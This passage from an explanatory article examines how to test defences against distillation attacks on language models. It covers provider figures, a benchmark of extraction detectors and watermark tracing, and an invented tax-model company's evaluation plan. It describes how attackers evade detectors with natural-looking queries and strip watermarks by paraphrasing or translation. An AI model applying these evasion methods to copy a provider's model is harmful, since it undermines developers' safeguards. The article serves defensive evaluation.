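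A success rate also covers only the attacks that the testers tried. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that outside researchers found a route to hidden reasoning that OpenAI's August fixes did not cover. OpenAI closed that route on 23 October.

Anthropic's figures come from real traffic. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The post's summary line calls this a reduction of more than 90% in the "rate of distillation". The statement quoted in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* refers instead to the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which is now 10 to 100 times lower.

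These descriptions mean different things. Reasoning tokens are only one kind of data, although Anthropic considers them the most valuable kind for a copyist, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A reader could take a lower "rate of distillation" to mean that fewer models are being copied or that they are being copied less well, and Anthropic can't observe either from its own servers.

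KultureGeek, a French technology site, points out that Anthropic took these measurements itself, on its own platform, and that they are not an independent audit. It also reports that Anthropic admits it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system. Neither KultureGeek nor The Straits Times gives the number of tokens before and after, the period counted, or how Anthropic decided which customers were distillers.

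### From withheld data to clone quality

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, writes that a clone's capabilities depend partly on how many of the target's outputs the attacker obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. To interpret a figure like Anthropic's, a tester therefore needs a curve of clone quality against the amount of data. Such curves often flatten as the data grows, and where the curve is flat, a large cut in data may barely lower the clone's quality.

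Here is a hypothetical example. A surrogate can reach at most 85%, however many reasoning traces it learns from. With a million traces it scores 82%, and each tenfold cut doubles its distance from the ceiling. For n traces, the score in percent is

Q(n) = 85 − 3 · (1,000,000/n)^0.301,

because 10^0.301 is about 2.

| Reasoning traces | Clone's score |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 100,000 | 79% |
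| 10,000 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 61% |

An attacker who used to get a million traces loses three points if the defence cuts that number by 90% and nine points if it cuts it by 99%, so it matters a good deal where in Anthropic's range the true figure lies. A smaller attacker who used to get 10,000 traces loses 12 points from a 90% cut. If the surrogate scored 55% before training, the 90% cut removes 11% of the large attacker's gain and 67% of the small attacker's, although it withholds the same share of the data from both.

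The effect of query count on clone quality varies widely. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, SeqKD's clone scored 60.54% with 10,000 queries and 61.10% with 1,000, so using 90% less data did not lower its score. That is weak evidence, because the surrogate could probably do most of the tasks before the first query. Among the image classifiers that Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber trained, the same cut lowered a pretrained ResNet-18's score by about 10 points and a SimpleNet's by 29.

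The attacker may also still have plenty of data. In a campaign as large as the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic alleged in February, a cut of 90 to 99% would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million exchanges. An attacker who knows that traces are scarce can save the successful attempts for the most useful problems.

Anthropic's figure is a rate, and attackers keep what they have already collected. If the rate falls to a tenth, they can still collect the same total in ten times as long. This delay could still be valuable, because a copy is worth less once the developer has replaced the original model.

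#### What the visible answers still teach

An attacker who gets no reasoning traces can still train a clone on the answers, summaries and tool use that every customer sees. Let V be that clone's score. Withholding reasoning cannot reduce the attacker's best score below V. If V is 77% in the example, the 99% cut lowers the clone's score by five points instead of nine.

OpenAI's surrogate-training study compared clones trained with and without exact traces, but the attack success rates come from a different experiment. To connect the two results, OpenAI would have to train a clone on the visible material plus the few traces that attackers can still recover.

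#### Extraction that nobody noticed

A provider can count only the extraction it recognises. Let f be the share of all extraction that the provider recognised before it introduced a defence, and r the fraction of this recognised part that remains afterwards. If the unrecognised part continues as before, the fraction of all extraction that remains is

fr + (1 − f).

With f at 80% and r at 1%, the provider would report a hundredfold reduction, but 20.8% would remain, which is a reduction of less than fivefold. An attacker with a million traces would be left with 208,000, and on the example's curve the clone would lose about 1.8 points instead of nine. If some of the blocked copyists switched to methods that the provider doesn't recognise, the clone would lose even less.

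#### Copying somebody else's model

Attackers may also turn to another provider. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the two Chinese developers did this after Anthropic tightened its defences. The report relies on unnamed sources, and no published logs or training data confirm it. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

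The report would fit OpenAI's own results, in which automated attackers recovered the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards 54.0% of the time. (According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI is now adding some of the newer protections to that model.) If the report is true, Anthropic's figure could be accurate while the copyists' clones are no worse than before. Anthropic would have protected Claude, but anyone worried about dangerous clones in general would have little reason to feel safer.

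If W is the score of a clone of the other provider's model, the attacker can still get at least

max(Q(n), V, W),

where n now includes the traces that the provider failed to notice. In the example, a true 90% cut leaves a score of 79%, and the visible material alone gives 77%. If a clone of a competitor's model scores 81%, the attacker ends up one point worse off than before the defence.

### What three detectors caught

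Liu and colleagues' benchmark also tested ways to detect extraction, and the results depended heavily on how the attacker chose the queries. The detectors examined queries in groups of 50. They included PRADA, MMD, which compares the overall mix of meanings in a group with that of ordinary traffic, and SEAT, which looks for queries that are unusually similar to each other. Liu and colleagues set the thresholds so that each detector should flag about 5% of ordinary groups.

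| Detector | QEDKS groups caught | SeqKD groups caught | Ordinary groups wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 4 |

QEDKS expanded three starting questions into 498 templated queries and 499 follow-ups, which explains why its queries stood out. SeqKD used a list drawn mostly from real chatbot conversations. At these thresholds, a detector that couldn't distinguish SeqKD from ordinary customers would still flag about one group in 20, so the two flagged SeqKD groups are no evidence that the detector can recognise the attack.

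The false alarm rates are very uncertain. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary groups would still have a one-in-16 chance of flagging none of the four. Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1% for its system. Supporting a rate that low takes about 3,000 ordinary cases with no false alarms, and most researchers would find it hard to collect that many, though a company with live traffic could do so easily.

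A provider that received equal traffic from both attacks could report that SEAT catches 21 of 40 groups, more than half. But the QEDKS attacker could switch to SeqKD's queries. In the benchmark's runs without a defence, the SeqKD clone scored 5.7 points lower than the QEDKS clone with the Qwen models, and some of that gap may come from training settings that the attacker could keep. With the Llama models, the SeqKD clone scored two points higher, so an attacker forced to switch would get a better clone.

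Real copyists may also send natural-looking queries. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own customers to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is about 56 requests per account, barely more than one of the benchmark's groups contains, and real people wrote them. A detector that examined only the text would have had little evidence of copying. Anthropic also uses other evidence, including payment methods and the timing of requests, according to KultureGeek.

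### Marks that didn't survive training

The benchmark tested three ways of marking answers so that a clone trained on them would carry a detectable signal. Radioactivity uses a watermark that favours words from a secret list, which changes with the preceding words. GINSEW adds a hidden periodic signal to the word probabilities. ADFP, a relative of antidistillation sampling, picks marks that a clone should absorb easily. With the Qwen models, none of them changed a clone's accuracy by more than 0.7 points, so a method could score perfectly on tracing without making clones much less accurate.

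The tracing also failed in most cases. The table shows the p-values for Radioactivity. Each is the probability of a signal at least as strong as the one observed if the clone had never learned from marked text. A small value is supposed to indicate copying.

| Clone | Trained on unmarked answers | Trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
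| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

The QEDKS clone trained on unmarked answers gave practically the same test result as the one trained on marked answers, so the mark can't be the reason for the result. A tester who looked only at the clone trained on marked answers would see what appears to be overwhelming proof that the mark had survived. Both clones are copies of the target, but if something other than the mark can trigger the test, it might also wrongly flag a model that wasn't copied from the target. For SODA, the clone trained on unmarked answers gave stronger evidence of the mark than the one trained on marked answers.

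ADFP's detector found nothing in the SeqKD and SODA clones, and its p-value for the marked QEDKS clone was about 0.88. GINSEW's signal-to-noise ratios were all below 10⁻¹⁹. Liu and colleagues see GINSEW's clearest separation with QEDKS, where the mark raised the ratio more than twentyfold, but the ratios are so close to zero that the increase could easily be rounding error.

DuFFin tests a model's ancestry without a mark, by giving the target and a suspect the same multiple-choice questions and measuring how often their answers agree. On 508 questions, the SeqKD and SODA clones agreed with the target about 25% of the time and the QEDKS clone 47%. Mistral-7B, a model from a different company, agreed 36% of the time. A small Qwen model scored highest, at 70.5%. It was supposedly an unrelated control, but it belongs to the target's own family. When each of the three clones was compared with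 each of the four controls, the clone scored higher in only two of the 12 comparisons.

### Rewriting the marked answers

Liu and colleagues also let the attacker rewrite the marked answers before training, either with the paraphrasing model DIPPER or by translating them into French and back. Here they used SeqKD with the Llama models. A clone trained on unmarked answers had an accuracy of 58.29%, and its answers had a similarity of 0.374 to the target's. The clone trained on ADFP's marked answers was two percentage points more accurate than that clone, and the one trained on GINSEW's was two points less accurate, but these differences may be due to chance.

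| Answers used for training | ADFP | GINSEW | Radioactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, not rewritten | 60.29%; 0.325 | 56.31%; 0.376 | 58.05%; 0.377 |
| Paraphrased | 56.67%; 0.140 | 56.17%; 0.167 | 56.05%; 0.173 |
| Translated and back | 48.86%; 0.035 | 51.11%; 0.047 | 48.62%; 0.088 |

Paraphrasing raised Radioactivity's p-value from 0.309 to 0.528, and translation raised it to 0.797, closer to the 0.901 of the clone trained on unmarked answers. The original 0.309 was already hardly a signal, although Liu and colleagues interpret the increases as a weakened one. ADFP's score was zero throughout. GINSEW's ratio rose after paraphrasing and fell after translation, but its values were also too small to mean much.

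The damage to the clones is clearer. Translation lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points. Paraphrasing lowered it by at most 3.6 points, which could be partly chance because each result comes from a single training run, but paraphrasing also roughly halved the clones' similarity to the target. With Radioactivity, the attacker who translated the answers lost more than nine points of accuracy to remove a mark that the owner couldn't have detected anyway. A tester who measured only the tracing signal would have counted this as a success for the attacker.

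These losses are partly due to crude tools. A capable rewriter, like the one in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, might remove a mark with much less damage to the clone.

### The case for counting upstream

Upstream measures, such as a count of blocked attacks, are fast enough to guide daily decisions. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says it often bans accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign. Training and scoring a clone could take much longer than that, and a fair comparison needs several clones in each arm of the experiment. A provider that adjusts its filters every week can't repeat the experiment each time, but it can rerun a set of automated attacks and check whether their success rate has gone up.

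Live traffic also contains the attackers a provider actually faces. Researchers designing a simulated attack have to guess at those attackers' budgets and methods.

An upstream measure has another advantage when the reduction is nearly complete. Training a clone tests only one surrogate and one training method, whereas text that the attacker never receives can't improve any surrogate. If a provider could show that no reasoning traces leak, there would be no need to test whether a larger surrogate or a better method could make more use of them. The only remaining concerns would be the visible answers and other sources. OpenAI's 0.2% is closer to this situation than a tenfold reduction in tokens, but the 0.9% success rate for current requests means that some attacks still succeed.

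Live traffic also helps to reveal the measures' drawbacks. A false positive rate of 0.1% would block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, and KultureGeek notes that customers flagged by mistake may find the charge hard to accept. The Tribune reports that Anthropic has also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

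The number of blocked attacks or banned accounts is harder to interpret than a success rate, because it depends on both how many attacks occur and how many are detected. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and that the pace increased significantly over the summer. There may have been more attacks, or OpenAI may have become better at finding them. Similarly, a fall could mean fewer attacks or worse detection.

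A provider can reduce this ambiguity by sending simulated extraction traffic through its live system without warning the team that runs the detectors. The share of this traffic that the team catches estimates f, at least for attacks like the simulated ones. The provider can also train clones on the visible answers plus different amounts of leaked reasoning, and use the resulting curve to estimate clone quality from later token counts. The curve would apply only to the surrogates and visible material in that experiment, so the provider would have to measure it again if it started showing customers longer summaries.

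## What does a complete test look like, from the threat to the claim?

A complete test begins with the harm the defender wants to prevent and ends with a claim that covers only the attackers it simulated. Suppose a company sells a language model for tax questions (the company and all figures in this example are invented). It has built an output-perturbing defence, which uses a small proxy model to pick wording that should degrade a surrogate trained on it. The company wants to know whether the defence works.

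### Writing the plan

The company fears that a rival will copy its model and sell the copy for less. Customers want correct answers, so the company measures task accuracy on 4,000 questions with definite answers. It estimates that a rival product would become a serious competitor at 75% accuracy. It writes this threshold down before training anything, because afterwards it would be tempted to pick one that the defence passes.

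The plan also describes the interface customers will use. They can send prompts and standing instructions, and they receive text with visible reasoning. They can't prefill an answer or see word probabilities.

Libon and colleagues advise testers to set budgets by considering what the attacker could afford relative to its next-best alternative. The company thinks a rival could collect 20,000 realistic tax questions. A tax expert might charge $20 for a worked solution, while an answer from the model costs two cents. A rival who would otherwise pay experts $400,000 could therefore buy 20 million answers from the model for the same money. The company can't train clones on that many answers, so it will keep increasing the number of answers per question until the protected clone stops improving.

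Oliynyk and colleagues recommend settling several other details before the experiments. The tester should state what data the attacker has and check it for accidental overlap with the target's training and test data. The tester should report whether each model was pretrained, and on what data. If the attacker uses the target to label a validation set (questions for checking progress during training), those queries should ideally count towards the query budget.

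Researchers often leave out details of their tests. Only a small fraction of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed explicitly defined the attacker, and some of those then ran experiments that didn't match the definition. In 29 papers, readers can't tell whether the surrogate started from pretrained weights. The 47 papers have no measure of clone quality in common.

These gaps make it hard to say which attack is strongest, so a defender can't simply look up the best known attack to test against. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the papers by four kinds of attacker data, three kinds of target output, and whether the surrogate shared the target's architecture. That gives 24 combinations, and they consider a comparison fair only within one of them. No combination has more than 11 papers, which is less than a quarter of the total, and six have none.

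The recommendations are for people who design attacks. Oliynyk and colleagues say that general guidelines for evaluating defences do not exist yet, but a simulated attack needs the same details whether an attacker or a defender runs it.

### Screening out weak defences

The company has several candidate defences but lacks the resources to test each one fully. Jiang's DistillGuard is a good template for a less demanding first round. The target answered each of 10,000 prompts once: 3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 open-ended. Jiang stored the answers, applied each defence to the same text, and trained every clone with identical settings. Differences between the clones therefore can't come from the target having happened to write better answers for one defence than for another.

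Stored answers can be used to test defences that edit finished text, but not antidistillation sampling, which needs new answers for every strength setting. Jiang left this kind of defence for later work.

A standardised test also repeats its flaws in every experiment. Jiang used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the starting point for the clones, the paraphraser in one of the defences, and the judge for open-ended answers. Jiang acknowledges that the judge may favour its own family but argues that this bias is the same in every experiment, so comparisons remain valid. The bias may differ for the paraphrasing defence, because those clones trained on text that the judge model had written. The undefended clone scored 8.20 out of 10 on open-ended questions, and the clones trained on increasingly heavy paraphrases scored 8.08, 8.24 and 8.41. With only 80 questions the rise could be chance,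 but a judge from another model family would have removed the doubt about bias.

Jiang simulated only a passive attacker. A stronger one, Jiang concedes, could combine several answers to the same question, check answers with a solver, or work out which defence the provider uses and adapt to it. The measured protection is therefore an upper bound. (An earlier passage in the paper calls it a lower bound, which is the wrong way round.)

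A test like DistillGuard can therefore rule out weak defences with little effort, but passing it doesn't show that a defence works. The invented company uses such a test to rule out all but one of its candidates.

### Letting a separate team adapt

The developers now fix the defence's proxy and strength setting, then give the defence to a team that had no part in building it. The team's bonus depends on how good a clone it can train from protected answers.

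The company must decide how much the team should know about the defence. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that a proper test attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence mechanism. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to secret keys, watermark rules or detector thresholds, and never sees the undefended answers. The company takes a middle course by giving the team the defence's code but withholding the proxy's weights, which it can keep secret and replace if they leak.

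The team may look at undefended answers only to train the clean arm. It gets a separate set of questions for checking its progress and never sees the 4,000 test questions. It has six weeks, and the company will have to state that limit in its claim, since the team might build a better attack with two more months.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend ablation studies, which add or remove one part of an attack at a time to find out what it contributes. The team does this by giving its attacker one new ability at a time. Each version of the attacker has its own no-target baseline, which uses published worked examples. The last version's baseline also includes reinforcement learning.

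After the team finds its best attack, it repeats that attack with new random seeds and a second set of 4,000 questions. The protected clone scored 83% the first time and 82% in the repeat, so the company reports 82%.

### The protection shrinks

The last column gives the share of the attacker's gain that the defence removes, (U − D)/(U − B).

| Invented attacker | No target (B) | Clean answers (U) | Protected answers (D) | Gain removed |
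|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a small model from the proxy's family on unchanged answers | 50% | 80% | 56% | 24/30 = 80% |
| Uses a larger model from another family | 58% | 82% | 67% | 15/24 = 63% |
| Also cleans and reweights the answers | 58% | 82% | 73% | 9/24 = 38% |
| Also collects five answers per question | 58% | 83% | 77% | 6/25 = 24% |
| Also continues with reinforcement learning | 68% | 85% | 82% | 3/17 = 18% |

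Every row tests the same defence. A company that stopped after the first row would report that the defence removes four fifths of what an attacker can gain by copying. But in the fourth row the protected clone passes the 75% threshold, and the attacker needs only more answers and some processing to achieve this, not a better model.

In the last row, the baseline has to include the ten points that this attacker gains from reinforcement learning without access to the target, because the defence can't prevent that gain. With the old baseline of 58%, the share removed would be 3/27, or 11%, which would make the defence look worse than it is.

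The three-point gap in that row is also uncertain. Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With five runs in each arm and 4,000 questions, the 95% margin is about 2.5 points, so the true gap could be from 0.5 to 5.5 points. If the 17-point gain were exact, the share removed would lie between 3% and 32%.

### Two more checks, from privacy research

Aerni and colleagues found similar problems in tests of defences against membership inference attacks, in which the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Researchers have proposed many defences that seem to prevent this but have no mathematical guarantees. Aerni and colleagues re-tested five of them on CIFAR-10 and concluded that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by an order of magnitude.

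One cause was averaging. If a defence reveals one person's record and perfectly protects everyone else's, its average result looks better as the dataset grows, even though that one person has no privacy. Something similar can happen with real data. On an undefended model, a standard attack identified about 4% of the training images while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of other images as training images. At the same false alarm rate, it identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time.

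Measuring this directly took 20,000 trained models. To test with fewer, Aerni and colleagues planted 500 unusually vulnerable items, such as mislabelled pictures, and trained 64 models per defence. Their attacks succeeded from two to more than 50 times as often as the averages over ordinary images had suggested. One defence, which trains the released model only on synthetic images, was among the most private of the five by the average but second worst for vulnerable items.

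In a clone test, a task that the defence fails to protect is the equivalent of a vulnerable record. The invented company therefore splits the questions behind the last row of its table into three equal groups. The defence lowers the clone's accuracy from 92% to 88% on personal income tax and from 89% to 84% on payroll. On cross-border cases, where the company earns most of its money, the clone's accuracy is 74% with or without the defence.

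Weak comparisons were another cause. Researchers had compared their defences with DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise at every step and can give provable privacy, but none of the five evaluations used a version with more than 80% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to 91%, giving up any meaningful privacy guarantee. Even so, every competing defence of similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as DP-SGD did.

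So the company also tries a very simple defence, which is to raise the target's sampling temperature until its accuracy falls from 91% to 89%, the same drop that the company's own defence causes. The best attacker's clone then scores 83%, compared with 82% under the company's own defence. That difference is well within the margin of error.

With this comparison, the company has trained 14 different models five times each, for a total of 70 runs. Aerni and colleagues needed a similar number for each defence, but their models were small image classifiers. For large language models, a company might have to save money by running the weaker attacks once and repeating only the strongest.

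### Wording the claim

The marketing department drafts this sentence: "Our defence prevents model theft, removing 80% of what a copyist could gain." The test did measure 80%, but against the weakest attacker, whose surrogate resembled the defender's proxy. "Prevents" is false even against that attacker, because the clone still gained six points.

The data support something more like this:

"We tested the defence against attackers with up to 20,000 tax questions and 100,000 requests, and with no access to prefilling or word probabilities. Attackers who trained on the answers as they received them got clones with at most 67% accuracy, compared with 82% without the defence. In six weeks, a separate team that knew how the defence works trained a clone with 82% accuracy, compared with 85% without the defence (margin 2.5 points). That accuracy is above the 75% at which we expect a copy to compete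 with our product. We found no protection for cross-border questions, and no clear advantage over raising the temperature. The defence lowers our own model's accuracy by two points."

This version still gives the company a reason to use some defence, since a careless copyist ends up well below 75%. A lawyer or regulator can also see from it that they should not rely on the defence against a skilled copyist. Libon and colleagues want such details to be a minimum reporting standard, with results for several kinds of attacker instead of one. They worry that an overstated defence could do more harm than none, because people who believe they are protected stop looking for something better.

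The claim of "no protection for cross-border questions" also needs careful wording. That group has only about 1,300 questions, so the test could miss a real loss of three or four points. The data support "we found no protection", but not "the defence gives no protection".

### Who should run the test?

The people who built a defence know it best, but they have little reason to keep attacking it after it has passed. Allouah and colleagues warn of a cat-and-mouse cycle in which researchers test each new defence only against the weak attacker that it implicitly assumes. The privacy re-tests suggest that outsiders can find much more, although outsiders also have an incentive, because a paper that breaks five defences attracts more attention than one that confirms them.

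An internal team can use the source code and generate millions of answers without having its accounts banned. But people outside the company may not trust its findings, and its managers may prefer not to hear them. It would be sensible for the internal team to search broadly for attacks, and for outsiders to repeat the strongest one and try some of their own. The company should agree in advance to let the outsiders publish whatever they find.

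Outsiders need permission to run such tests. Oliynyk and colleagues strongly recommend trying attacks on real services, because research models may not behave like commercial ones, but they warn that copying a commercial model, even for science, may destroy its owner's intellectual property. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using only open-weight models, and state that their benchmark doesn't authorise anyone to extract a model. A provider can resolve the conflict by giving testers authorised accounts on a copy of its service if they agree to delete the clones afterwards.

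### What to publish

A reader needs the attacker's budgets, the interface, the starting models, the baselines, the number of runs and the scores. These details give little help to someone trying to copy a model. Oliynyk and colleagues also ask researchers to publish negative results, so that others don't repeat the same work, and to release documented code, though they acknowledge that code can help attackers too.

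Libon and colleagues limited this risk by using only techniques that other researchers had already described. Jiang saw little danger in publishing an attack as simple as training on unchanged answers, but wrote that the planned work on adaptive attacks would need more careful ethical consideration.

Secrecy is not a reliable way for a provider to avoid the problem, because a defence that works only while nobody knows about it can fail as soon as its details leak. Libon and colleagues describe a source-code leak that revealed two measures in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. One silently inserted descriptions of non-existent tools into the model's instructions, and the other summarised the model's reasoning between uses of real tools.

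The invented company could decide separately whether to publish each part of its strongest attack. Withholding the cleaning script would achieve little, because anyone who looks at the damaged answers could write one. If the team found an unknown weakness in this defence, the company could report the resulting scores at once, share the method privately with the outside testers, and publish it once the defence is repaired. It shouldn't leave out the scores, since customers would then believe a claim that the company knows to be false.

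### When to test again

Libon and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation whenever the interface changes. The tax company would repeat it after changes such as showing longer reasoning, returning word probabilities or adding prefilling. It would also repeat it for each new version of its own model, because the defence may alter the new model's answers differently and a clone may be able to learn more from it.

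A better public model can make the result obsolete even if the company changes nothing. Suppose somebody releases a free model that scores 78% on the tax questions after training on published examples. The strongest attack raises its score to 88% with clean answers and 87% with protected ones. The share removed is now 10%, or 1 of the 10 points gained from clean answers. The 78% matters more, because a rival can now pass the 75% threshold without sending the company any requests. No defence of the target's answers can prevent that, so the company has to reconsider which harm it is trying to prevent.

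A full test after every small change would be too expensive, so the company can keep its strongest attack ready and rerun it on a fixed schedule and after each of these events. If the protected clone does clearly better than before, the old claim is out of date. Otherwise the claim can stand for now, but rerunning the old attack can't show whether the change has made a new one possible, so the separate team still needs to make a new attempt from time to time.
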